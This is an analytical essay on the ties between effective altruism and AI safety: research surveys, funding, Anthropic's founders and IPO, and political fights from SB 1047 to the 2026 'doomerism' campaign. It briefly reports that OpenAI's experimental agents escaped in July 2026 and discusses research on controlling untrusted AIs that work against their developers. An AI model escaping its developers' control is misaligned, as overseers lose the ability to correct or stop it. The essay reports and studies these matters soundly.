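Nobody appears to have run a representative survey that asks AI safety researchers whether they are effective altruists or longtermists. This would be difficult because nobody has a complete list of AI safety researchers. A survey of the people who wrote the 383 papers Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed, many of which are about noisy data, would probably find few effective altruists, while a survey of LessWrong readers would find many more.

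*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) came closest to measuring how many alignment researchers are effective altruists, but none of its seven main results addresses that question. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, who work at the technology company AE Studio, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in early 2024 about their personality, politics and views on research. They recruited nearly all of them through a post on LessWrong, and most were under 30, so the sample leans towards the part of the field closest to effective altruism.

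MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 people at a time with experienced safety researchers, surveyed its former fellows in the third quarter of 2025. The 123 responses cover jobs, publications and funding, but not whether anyone belongs to the effective altruism movement, and MATS (2026) warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to reply. MATS also recommends that applicants use the 80,000 Hours career guide and a board of effective altruist opportunities, so the recruitment path that Ahmed and colleagues described still exists. But a student who uses a job board needn't share the beliefs of the people who run it, and Olvera reports that many recruits now join because of AI itself.

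There is better evidence on how many people in effective altruism prioritise AI risks than on how many people in AI safety come from effective altruism. Pedersen and Moss (2025) analysed about 1,850 responses from people in the effective altruism community in *EA Survey 2024 cause prioritization*. AI risks and global health tied for first place. AI risks were called a top priority by 35 per cent of respondents and global health by 30 per cent, and about 70 per cent put each at or near the top. Participation is voluntary, and the 2022 *EA Survey* had about 3,000 responses to the same kind of question, so some of the change since then may come from who stopped answering.

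In Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, respondents also divided an imaginary budget. On average, they gave 35 per cent to longtermist causes, 36.6 per cent to helping people in the near term and 24.3 per cent to animals. The most engaged members gave 38.9 per cent to longtermist causes, compared with 29.7 per cent among the less engaged. This affects outsiders' impressions, because the people who speak at conferences and run organisations come mostly from the engaged group.

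A second survey had different results. AE Studio also questioned people active in more than ten of the movement's cause areas, and *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that they were lukewarm about longtermism and thought AI risk was less promising than causes such as global health. The two surveys sampled different parts of the movement, and neither supports the idea that effective altruists have collectively moved to AI.

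None of this shows what share of safety researchers are effective altruists. If 35 per cent of Pedersen and Moss's respondents ranked AI first, that is about 650 people, but many of them will be students, donors or people with unrelated jobs. Their answers would be the same whether effective altruists made up a tenth of the field or nine-tenths.

To gauge support for longtermism, Pedersen and Moss asked whether people who want to do good should care most about how their actions affect the very distant future. The average answer was neutral because respondents were split between agreeing and disagreeing. Those who agreed also tended to give AI a higher priority. A reader objected that AI could kill people within ten years, so people don't need longtermism to care about it. The reply was that people who rated AI highly gave almost twice as much of the imaginary budget to longtermist causes.

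The budget question is weak evidence, because it used the label "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)", which anyone worried about AI might have picked. The question about the long-term future is better evidence. Among effective altruists, longtermism and worry about AI do go together, though Alexander and Nanda may be right that nobody needs longtermism to worry about AI. The survey can't show which belief came first, and it gives no evidence about safety researchers outside the movement.

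### Anthropic

The ties are closest at Anthropic. The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei founded the company in 2021 with five other people who had left OpenAI. Tallinn led its first investment round, of $124 million, and Anthropic also named Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt, James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic Ventures) as investors. Bankman-Fried led the second round in 2022, and FTX and its sister company put in about $500 million. FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to help repay FTX's customers.

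Four of the five named investors in the first round are therefore connected to funders in the table. Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences together supplied about 84 per cent of philanthropic AI safety money in 2025. Most of that money came from fortunes made outside Anthropic, such as Moskovitz's at Facebook and Schmidt's at Google. But most of the people who pay for independent checks on Anthropic have also invested in it, which strengthens Williams's complaint about conflicts of interest.

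Members of the movement have also held formal power over Anthropic. In 2023 the company named the first five trustees of the body that helps choose its board, including Christiano, Robinson and the head of RAND. Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband, later joined the staff. Scribner notes that Time magazine found deep ties to effective altruism among Anthropic's early employees and funders.

Scribner adds that neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei has identified as an effective altruist. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term and thought it rather outdated. Their critics doubt this. Torres calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and says Dario Amodei was among the very first effective altruists. There is some support for the claim about Dario. According to Moore, he took Giving What We Can's pledge while still a student. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record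 IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that Jared Kaplan, another Anthropic founder, got to know Dario on a car journey they spent discussing which charitable causes could do the most good.

The denials can be true despite the ties, because a person can keep a pledge, marry into the movement's inner circle and still not want to be called an effective altruist. Mjreard complained that many people in AI safety now avoid the name. Saying that Anthropic has no connection with effective altruism would be misleading, given who founded, funded and helped govern it. But Torres's description goes too far. Anthropic builds and sells some of the most capable AI models in the world, which many effective altruists think it should not do. It also now answers to public shareholders, most of whom presumably bought the stock to make money.

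### A hundred billion dollars in promises

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The offer price of $83 valued the company at $1.5 trillion. According to CBS News, the shares opened at $111.50, briefly rose high enough to value the company at more than $2 trillion, and fell back to about $95 by mid-afternoon.

Anthropic's seven founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their shares. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued their holdings in October at about $99 billion, based on the last private share price. The pledge was worth $112 billion at the offer price a month later, and would be worth about $128 billion at $95 a share. The company's filing calls the pledge voluntary and revocable. Anthropic also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the offer price, into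 a public benefit fund. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, points out that the company matches employees' gifts by up to three to one, and that the value of all these promises rises and falls with the share price.

If the founders kept their pledge, the fund received its shares and the donors gave away 5 per cent of the total each year, their annual giving would be about $9 billion. That is more than four times what the effective altruism movement directed in 2025. A tenth of that $9 billion would roughly equal everything Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

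Torres expects the listing to bring effective altruism "billions and billions of dollars". That may happen, but the donors decide where the money goes, and they have made few firm choices. Moore says that many of the people about to become rich from AI belong to the effective giving movement, but admits that nobody knows when the money will arrive or whether its owners will follow the movement's principles in giving it away. Peter Singer told Pollard he hopes the money will help people in extreme poverty. Most employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until the spring of 2027.

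Coefficient Giving says it is spending quickly partly because organisations need time to hire and plan, so grants made now will help them use a later wave of donations well. If that wave comes mainly from Anthropic's founders and staff, a large part of the field will rely on people whose wealth depends on one AI company. Independent groups that might have to report that Anthropic's next model is unsafe would then be seeking funding from the company's shareholders.

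### The charge that the movement funds itself

Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) appeared four days after the listing. It accepts that bednets are a good use of charity but objects that most of the money now supports "a self-selecting, insular subculture based around the tech industry", through conferences, fellowships and think tanks. It reports that Coefficient Giving made about $840 million in grants in 2025, of which nearly $490 million went to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety, and only about $150 million to global health.

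The first of those figures fits Moore's estimate that half of Coefficient Giving's money went to catastrophic risks. The second fits less well, because 35 per cent of about $1 billion is $350 million. Jacobin used *EA Grants Database* (Foerster, 2026), which is built from what funders publish. Funders publish some grants late and others never, and the database may also differ in how it counts money that passes through GiveWell. Jacobin also looked at only one funder. Across the whole movement, about half of the money in 2025 went to global health.

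Jacobin also argues that AI safety fails the movement's own test because it is neither neglected nor tractable. To show that it isn't neglected, the article cites Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation. But that is what investors think a company that sells AI is worth, which is weak evidence of how much anyone spends on making AI safe. The article's argument about tractability is stronger. In the survey by Berg and colleagues, alignment researchers generally did not think their field was on track to solve its main problem. An effective altruist could answer that a small chance of success is enough when the stakes are so high, though that reasoning would justify almost any grant.

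Coefficient Giving had partly replied two months earlier, writing that its goal is to make progress on important problems, that moving money is only a means, and that it expects to keep turning down many good proposals. Some of its money also goes to people with no obvious ties to the subculture. It gave $10 million to help the Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman start an institute that will draw leading mathematicians into AI safety.

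A more basic reply is that research money nearly always pays researchers. A cancer charity spends most of its income on oncologists in rich countries, and nobody accuses it of funding itself, because the treatments are for everyone. If AI safety work prevents a catastrophe, everyone will benefit from that too.

But it is much harder for outsiders to check whether alignment research has made anyone safer than whether a cancer treatment works. In practice, people inside the network often judge one another's work. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs the active approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, and Tsimerman's came through 12 days after the first conversation. Some of the money also goes to other grantmakers in the network. Coefficient Giving has donated to BlueDot, which began making grants of its own in 2026, while Moskovitz, Tallinn and a fund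 that began at the Centre for Effective Altruism are all paying for another new grantmaker, Lightcone Commons. As a result, a small group of people decides both what the field works on and whether the work is any good. This doesn't make the research bad, and speed is reasonable if dangerous AI may be only a few years away.

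## What the tie has done to research agendas

If one small circle funds and judges much of the independent work on AI safety, the problems that interest that circle will probably get more attention than they otherwise would. Critics make the stronger claim that effective altruism and longtermism have drawn researchers towards imagined catastrophes and away from people whom AI already harms. Defenders of the movement think it got important problems studied years early. Both claims depend on what researchers would have done without the movement, but nearly all the data are about what they did.

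### Two groups that rarely write together

The best data on who works with whom come from *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. The study began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, most of them general meetings on machine learning or language processing. It kept the 6,442 papers that used at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms and that a language model then classified as relevant. Of these, 45 per cent used only safety terms, 46 per cent used only ethics terms, and the rest used both.

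The study then traced co-authorship among the 4,564 people who had written at least two such papers, and found that 83.1 per cent of ties joined people on the same side. Its figures for each side imply that about half the ties would have done so if people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, so the separation is real but has to be measured against that baseline.

The two sides also overlap more than the 83 per cent suggests. The study classed 51 per cent of these authors as having used terms from both fields. That figure exaggerates the overlap, because one passing mention of fairness is enough to put a safety researcher in that group, but the two sides still aren't completely separate.

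The shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers mostly pass through a few people, largely because a few scientists write with a great many others. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of these chains, but when the study shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1 per cent still lay on 52.9 per cent. A better sign of distance between the two fields is that only 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other in five steps, compared with 21.5 per cent under shuffled labels.

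Safety and ethics researchers don't discuss each other's work much either. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score how far each paper in their comparison engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' concerns. They classed 95.4 per cent of the papers as disengaged. Only 59 papers engaged with the other field and tried to combine the concerns, while 32 attacked the other field's outlook. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to do so.

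Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the two fields overlap most on value alignment, the problem of giving AI systems acceptable goals, which people worried about extinction did much to promote. They overlap least on robustness, the ordinary engineering of systems that withstand errors and attacks. A fifth of the disengaged papers dealt with robustness, but none of the 59 bridging papers did. If effective altruism had caused the split, the gap should be widest on the topics closest to the movement, and this pattern is closer to the opposite. The evidence is only suggestive, since a paper on corrupted images may simply have little to do with ethics.

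### "Money and presence"

Money might keep AI safety and AI ethics apart by determining who can afford to do research and who takes part in discussing it. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 of them for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). They recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which tries to bring the two fields together. About 71 per cent of the respondents worked in universities, and over 90 per cent were in North America or Europe.

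One interviewee, a governance researcher with more than ten years' experience, said of the conference that "the safety groups have money and presence". That fits what is known about funding, but it is one person's impression of one event, and the remark doesn't mention effective altruism.

The study was about why so few researchers investigate AI's effects on people by studying people. Respondents from every discipline valued such research more than they did it. Technical researchers valued it less than social scientists did, and worked less often with other disciplines. The biggest obstacles were lack of time and money, which all the disciplines felt about equally. One interviewee estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another lost a grant and had to abandon an experiment on how people interact with AI that would have cost about $300,000. A third had a supervisor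 who only wanted to beat benchmarks and reach AGI.

Computer science departments would face these pressures even if there were no effective altruist charities. Bo and colleagues blame funders for advertising grants in technical terms that discourage other proposals, but the two programmes they name belong to OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute. A critic could reply that the movement's ideas had already reached both organisations. If so, the influence came through people and arguments, and counting grants will not reveal it.

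### What company frameworks leave out

*Whose Safety?* argues that most company safety frameworks have no trigger for discrimination, so they don't require anyone to check whether a model works worse for Black users or puts them at a disadvantage in housing or the courts. This also affects research, because staff build tests for the dangers a framework lists, and those tests influence what counts as progress and therefore which research gets funded and published. Besides NVIDIA, Cohere is an exception, because its framework covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

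The paper draws on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that the modern West treats the white middle-class man as if he stood for all humanity. On this reading, people call a harm a catastrophe if it would reach him and call it bias if it falls on others.

Of the 2,182 safety papers in the study, eight mention race and none names Black communities. This is partly because the study's sorting rules put most work on social bias under ethics, as the paper acknowledges. A more telling result, which doesn't depend on those rules, is that only three of 254 papers focused on race describe racial harm in the language of safety. Some of the others found that safety measures, including toxic-language filters and even alignment training, harm speakers of African American English, but researchers still treated that harm as a matter for ethics.

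The argument is weak where it moves from company frameworks to published research. Hardly any conference papers are about tests for dangerous abilities, though such papers should be common if the frameworks determined what people study. Ethics research also kept growing as safety research expanded. Between 2020 and 2025, safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282 a year, ethics papers from 318 to 1,213, and ethics papers focused on race from 17 to 69. Ethics research might have grown faster without the competition, but these figures can't show that.

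The argument is stronger when it is about research inside companies. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers published by five AI companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and universities came to do almost all the work on ethics and bias. This gap is serious because only the companies can see how millions of people use their models. A university researcher who suspects that a chatbot gives Black patients worse medical advice usually can't get the records that would settle the question.

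Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and "x-risk" ideology, by which they mean a focus on unlikely but catastrophic futures. Commercial incentives alone could explain much of the pattern, since a company that documents bias in its own product gives evidence to people who might sue it. Universities didn't do much better, with only 6 per cent of their papers on generative AI covering high-stakes matters such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 4 per cent of the companies' papers. Bo and colleagues note that the large companies have very recently started to publish studies of how real users engage with AI.

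### Trust in place of checking

A community can also affect research through the standard of proof it accepts. Ahmed and colleagues had described the field's reliance on trust and reputation, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) treats it as a weakness to correct. In most of machine learning, a method that works 99.9 per cent of the time is a success, but a safety researcher may need to show that a system will never do something terrible, even though the system may be trying to pass the test. Navaie thinks such claims need much stronger evidence than a respected colleague's word.

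The proposal sets out eight duties. Researchers would publish their plans in advance, report failures as well as successes, disclose funding and special access to models, and keep a list of what they don't know. For any major safety claim, they would have an independent team try to disprove the result. Sensitive material could stay private, but a named committee would have to record what it withheld and why. The duties grow with the stakes, so an exploratory essay would have to meet far lighter requirements than a claim that a model is safe to release.

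In a pilot check of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations properly and none cited an independent test of its main claim. The sample is very small and Navaie coded it alone, but even at the top of the margin of error, only 28 per cent of alignment papers would cite such a test. Navaie calls the code itself a proposal whose benefits nobody has yet shown.

It is hard to blame effective altruism for the missing checks, since Navaie says independent replication is uncommon in mainstream AI research too. But the movement's concentrated funding could make the problem easier to fix. A laboratory that adopts these duties alone loses time to its rivals, whereas a funder the size of Coefficient Giving could make independent testing a condition of its grants.

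### Problems that became ordinary research

Some people in AI safety have openly tried to change what others study. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) argued that good datasets and benchmarks make a vague goal workable and "spur large community research efforts", and that early safety work can set precedents for later systems. The field has had successes by that standard.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" put scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work people can't easily check, on the research agenda in 2016. In 2021 Open Philanthropy invited proposals on interpretability and on better uses of human feedback. "Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies" (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Human feedback, including ways to extend it to tasks that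 people struggle to judge, accounted for 39 per cent of the papers and interpretability for 24 per cent.

Tests for dangerous abilities developed in a similar way. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Christiano's Alignment Research Center, which had received Future Fund money, helped test whether the model could gather resources and copy itself. Companies and government institutes now run many such tests, though few appear in conference papers.

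None of this proves that the research would not have happened without the money. Delaney and colleagues write that companies have other reasons to do safety research, since it improves their reputation, helps with regulation, and can make their products more useful. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots much better at answering questions, which is reason enough for any company to pay for it. Interpretability could help companies obey laws that require them to explain automated decisions, and AI ethics researchers have long wanted such explanations for their own purposes.

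Outside money probably matters most where companies have little reason to act. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on controlling untrusted AIs, which means limiting the damage a model can do even if it is working against its developer. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had supported since 2021, published an influential paper on the subject in December 2023. Companies and the British institute have since taken up the idea. The work on control is better evidence of donors' influence than the growth of interpretability, because for a time donors were paying for work that the leading companies weren't publishing.

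### The welfare of AI systems

Effective altruism also clearly influenced research on whether AI systems could suffer and what people would owe them if so, a question that companies had no obvious commercial reason to study. Philosophers had discussed the rights of robots decades earlier, but effective altruists did much to turn the subject into a line of research. Brian Tomasik, a writer in the movement, asked in a 2014 paper whether programs that learn from rewards matter morally, and Shulman and Bostrom later wrote about how humans might share the world with digital minds. It was natural for people who already gave moral weight to chickens and to strangers on other continents to extend that concern to machines that could feel.

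In November 2024 a group that included Robert Long, formerly of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, published *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*. It urged companies to acknowledge the question of AI welfare, assess their systems for signs of consciousness and prepare policies. One co-author, Kyle Fish, had by then joined Anthropic to work on the subject. Anthropic announced a research programme on "model welfare" in April 2025, and a few months later it let some of its models end abusive conversations.

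Strauss and colleagues attribute companies' interest in the values and consciousness of models to the philosophy of existential risk. This seems only partly right, because that philosophy is about the danger AI poses to people. Concern for the welfare of models comes more from effective altruism's impartiality towards anyone who can feel. It can even conflict with safety, because someone who thinks a model can suffer may object to retraining it or shutting it down, which are two of the main ways to deal with a dangerous model.

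Little has been published on the subject still. *Whose Safety?* found one paper on it among the 2,182. Companies would probably have had to face the question eventually even without the movement, since a Google engineer claimed in 2022 that the company's chatbot was sentient, and many users now talk to chatbots as if they were people. The movement's most likely effect was to get trained researchers working on it several years sooner.

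### What would show that the money mattered

The studies of separate literatures don't compare researchers who had effective altruist funding with those who didn't. Their results would look much the same if the split came from training rather than funding, because computer scientists tend to write with computer scientists and sociologists with sociologists. The co-authorship data also begin in 2020, years after Open Philanthropy started funding AI safety, so they don't show what the field was like before that funding. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that explaining the institutional divide would take fieldwork they did not do.

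To test fairly whether its grants change what people study, a funder could let an outside team compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. If the two groups had similar records when they applied, but three years later the winners wrote more about extinction and co-wrote less often with ethics researchers, the grant would be a likely cause. The same test should apply to other funders. The Omidyar Network, for example, helped pay for the study by Strauss and colleagues, and its grants may also affect what people study.

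The collapse of FTX created a rough version of this experiment, because some researchers had already received their Future Fund grants and others never got theirs, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work. A study could compare what the two groups did next. It would have to account for other funders who stepped in and the possibility that better-known people were paid first, and it would have to include people who left the field. A grant can change research agendas without changing anyone's views, for example by allowing a person who already fears AI to study it instead of taking a job in software.

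Even a clear effect on safety researchers wouldn't show that the money came at the expense of AI ethics, because effective altruist donors mostly compare AI safety with causes such as pandemics, malaria and factory farming. If Moskovitz and Tuna had never heard of AI risk, their money would more likely have gone to bednets than to audits of hiring software. AI safety more plausibly competes with AI ethics for students, conference places and ministers' attention. Measuring that competition would require finding out what the people who went into AI safety would otherwise have done.

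## Why public debate treats the three as one

Few people outside the field know which researchers write papers together or which foundation funds them. Most people who connect AI safety with effective altruism probably learned to do so from the news. Two of the stories that spread the connection broke in the autumn of 2023, a year after the collapse of FTX made effective altruism notorious. A fight over a California bill followed in 2024, and the Trump administration's campaign came in September 2026.

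### Fellows in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings in Fortune, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation, and each had one of these fellows. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Politico linked the fellows to a network "pushing Washington to focus on the technology's long-term risks", and critics feared that Congress would put off rules with a more immediate effect on tech companies. Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* noted that Politico had also tracked the movement's influence on AI policy in Britain.

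The arrangement was legal, because a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay fellows who work in government. Lazzaro still saw it as Silicon Valley trying to sway officials "quietly from the inside". Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, similarly complained in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress".

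Calling this funder "the AI industry" is a stretch. Some of the fellows worked on export controls that limit sales of advanced chips to China, a policy chipmakers have little reason to welcome. While Senator Jim Banks's office had a fellow on staff, it helped draft letters questioning Nvidia's dealings with China.

The complaint about one donor's influence is better founded. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places the fellows, started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy and received another $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it takes no policy positions. It has placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. A source close to the institute said some fellows doubt effective altruist ideas, and a few have published essays against the movement's more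 apocalyptic arguments. A donor who pays for AI staff in both parties' offices probably affects which problems those offices notice, but the funding doesn't show what any particular fellow believes.

### The firing of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, with little explanation. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and four days later the company agreed to rehire him.

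Journalists quickly blamed effective altruism for the crisis at OpenAI. Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, compared it with the fall of FTX. Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) reported that three of the six directors had "deep ties" to the movement. This was plainly true of Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley, who sat on the board of Effective Ventures. OpenAI had claimed that "none of our board members are effective altruists", which The Daily Beast rightly called false. Jaan Tallinn, one of the field's biggest donors, encouraged the journalists' interpretation when he told Semafor that the crisis showed the weakness of "voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes".

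The evidence linking the other directors to effective altruism was thin. Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora, had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook, sat on the board of his software company and voiced similar worries about AI. Semafor also described the views of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, as broadly sympathetic to the movement. A reply, *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*, pointed out that nobody had mentioned D'Angelo on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Toner's name appeared 87 times and McCauley's 24. It also asked whether everyone who thinks AI could cause extinction, including Alan Turing, counts as sympathetic to effective altruism.

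If everyone who fears AI counts as an effective altruist, then every warning about AI comes from effective altruists by definition, and no evidence could show otherwise.

The movement featured little in later accounts of the firing. OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the review, the board acted because it had stopped trusting Altman, not because it was concerned about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Toner also described a loss of trust. She said that Altman had lied to other directors to get her removed after she co-wrote a paper that rated Anthropic's approach to safety above OpenAI's (Fortune, 2024).

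So safety was part of the background to the quarrel, and OpenAI's summary came from a board that had strong reasons to want the matter closed. But neither account describes the directors as firing Altman to slow down AI. By the time these accounts appeared, people were already using the early version of the story to argue about policy. In January 2024, *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress*, an article from the Brussels think tank CEPS, cited the affair as a sign that fear of rogue AI was gaining ground among decision makers.

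### "EA just doing EA things"

The association became a line of attack in the debate over California's bill SB 1047. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have to test these models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make weapons of mass destruction, and be able to shut them down in an emergency. They would also have to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe, which the bill defined as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

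The state senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, and the technology industry then mobilised against it. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, responded to a list of supporters linked to effective altruism with "EA just doing EA things." Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, quotes Wiener comparing the fight to the street gangs of *West Side Story* and admitting, "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is."

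The label had a factual basis. The Center for AI Safety, which had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, co-sponsored the bill and drafted much of it. Gorrell wrote in *Gavin Newsom Vetos Effective Altruism's AI Bill in Win for Silicon Valley* that the centre had "all but authored" it. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, traced Wiener's ties to the movement back to housing. Open Philanthropy had given $500,000 to California YIMBY, which campaigns for more homebuilding and had sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills. That may help explain how Wiener came to know people in the movement, but it has no bearing on whether AI developers should test their models.

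Ball also argued, in Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, that almost everyone relevant outside the effective altruism community opposed the bill. Yet its supporters included Hinton, Bengio, Elon Musk, the youth group Encode Justice and the campaign group Economic Security California. Anthropic, the AI company with the closest ties to the movement, asked for large changes before its chief executive came to favour the bill, which suggests that it was not simply the movement's bill.

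Many critics objected to the bill for reasons unrelated to who had drafted it. Andrew Ng, a former head of Google Brain, called it the wrong kind of regulation and wanted laws against particular harms, such as fake pornography made without the subject's consent. Others found its standards vague and objected to requiring developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face agreed with the aim of holding developers accountable, but told Goldman that public bodies and groups of researchers might also train models of this size, and that the bill seemed designed only for large companies.

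Supporters tried to separate the bill from fears of extinction. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the centre's lobbying arm, told the broadcaster KQED that nobody had to believe "AI-terminator-wakes-up-and-kills-everyone scenarios" to support it, because ordinary hackers could use AI to attack power grids or help make a biological weapon. *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) reported that Wiener and two co-sponsors were far more concerned with catastrophes well short of extinction. Lovely accused opponents of talking about existential risk to distract from what the bill required. Representative Zoe Lofgren, for instance, complained that it leaned towards "hypothetical existential risks", though the bill covered harms far smaller than extinction, such as $500 million in damage.

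Lofgren's suspicion was understandable, because the centre is best known for its one-sentence statement on extinction. But a law can be useful for reasons that matter less to its drafters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, after warning of a "chilling effect" on the industry. That month he signed several laws on AI fakes of actors and political candidates, which also aim to prevent harm from AI.

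Hendrycks, who runs the centre, was then the public face of the bill that Gorrell called "Effective Altruism's AI Bill" in a headline. Two years later he was warning the public about utilitarians in AI companies. Either the label never described him well or he changed his mind, but the label doesn't help anyone judge the bill in either case.

### From a Pentagon contract to a campaign

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, criticized the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism on 27 February 2026, in a dispute about a contract. His remark often appears alongside the attacks of that September. Forlini, for example, quotes it immediately after a September post without giving the remark's date.

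Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) describes months of negotiation over the company's refusal to let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth wanted access for every lawful purpose. In his post, which *Department of War* reproduces on the Effective Altruism Forum, he accused Anthropic of "duplicity", mocked its "defective altruism" and said he would designate the company a risk to the military's supply chain. CFR, a foreign policy think tank, recounts that the Pentagon's top research official called Dario Amodei "a liar" and that President Trump announced a government-wide ban on Anthropic's tools. In late August a federal judge ruled for Anthropic against Hegseth. *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (Calvert, 2026) treats the decision as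 a warning about weak claims of national security.

Neither exception concerned extinction or future generations, and a civil liberties lawyer could have asked for both. But Hegseth called the company's reasons for refusing him "effective altruism", months before the argument about a slowdown.

The September campaign had a different trigger. OpenAI's experimental agents escaped in July, and Jacob Coxon issued a public warning when he left Anthropic in early September. On 11 September, Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) reported the first pushback from the Defense Department. In the same period, the heads of several leading AI companies, including Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Musk, called for slower development.

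Trump rejected the idea at once. On 14 September he told Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that "the robots will not be taking over" and that the whole thing was a hoax. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X and promised that the United States would stay "AI DOMINANT". Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that effective altruism and the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". David Sacks revived his phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex". By 17 September, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) had described an organised effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

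The following week a memo circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained it for Axios and reported on it in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. Its author accused effective altruists of building "the AI-doom pipeline", of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living", and of now putting possible machine minds ahead of Americans.

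The memo named Amodei and his sister Daniela among the people who built the movement's network, and called their family and professional ties "The Anthropic knot". It also mentioned Sam Bankman-Fried, abortion and veganism, though it did not connect the last two directly to Amodei. People close to the administration told Curi and Caputo that Amodei was an easy target because of his politics and his focus on safety. A senior official said White House staff had advised months earlier against a meeting with Trump because "Dario's a little too weird". Anthropic has long denied that it belongs to the movement.

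Reports differ on whose memo it was. According to Curi and Caputo, a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work for the White House wrote it, and it then circulated there. The news agency AFP, in a story eNCA carried in November, called it "a White House memo". Curi and Caputo's account is more detailed and more reliable, since they had the document. On their account, the memo shows what Trump's allies thought would persuade him and isn't a statement of government policy.

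The four complaints in its main list are all about whom effective altruists care for: foreigners (global health charity), shrimp (animal welfare), hypothetical people (longtermism) and machine minds (research on AI welfare). Even if all four are fair, they don't help a reader judge whether AI agents are likely to escape again.

Hostility also came from the left. Futrelle (2026), in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, argued that effective altruism's excesses are far worse than the doomerism Trump complained about. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, wrote that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified their wealth. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were "crazy" and dangerous.

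### One-line definitions

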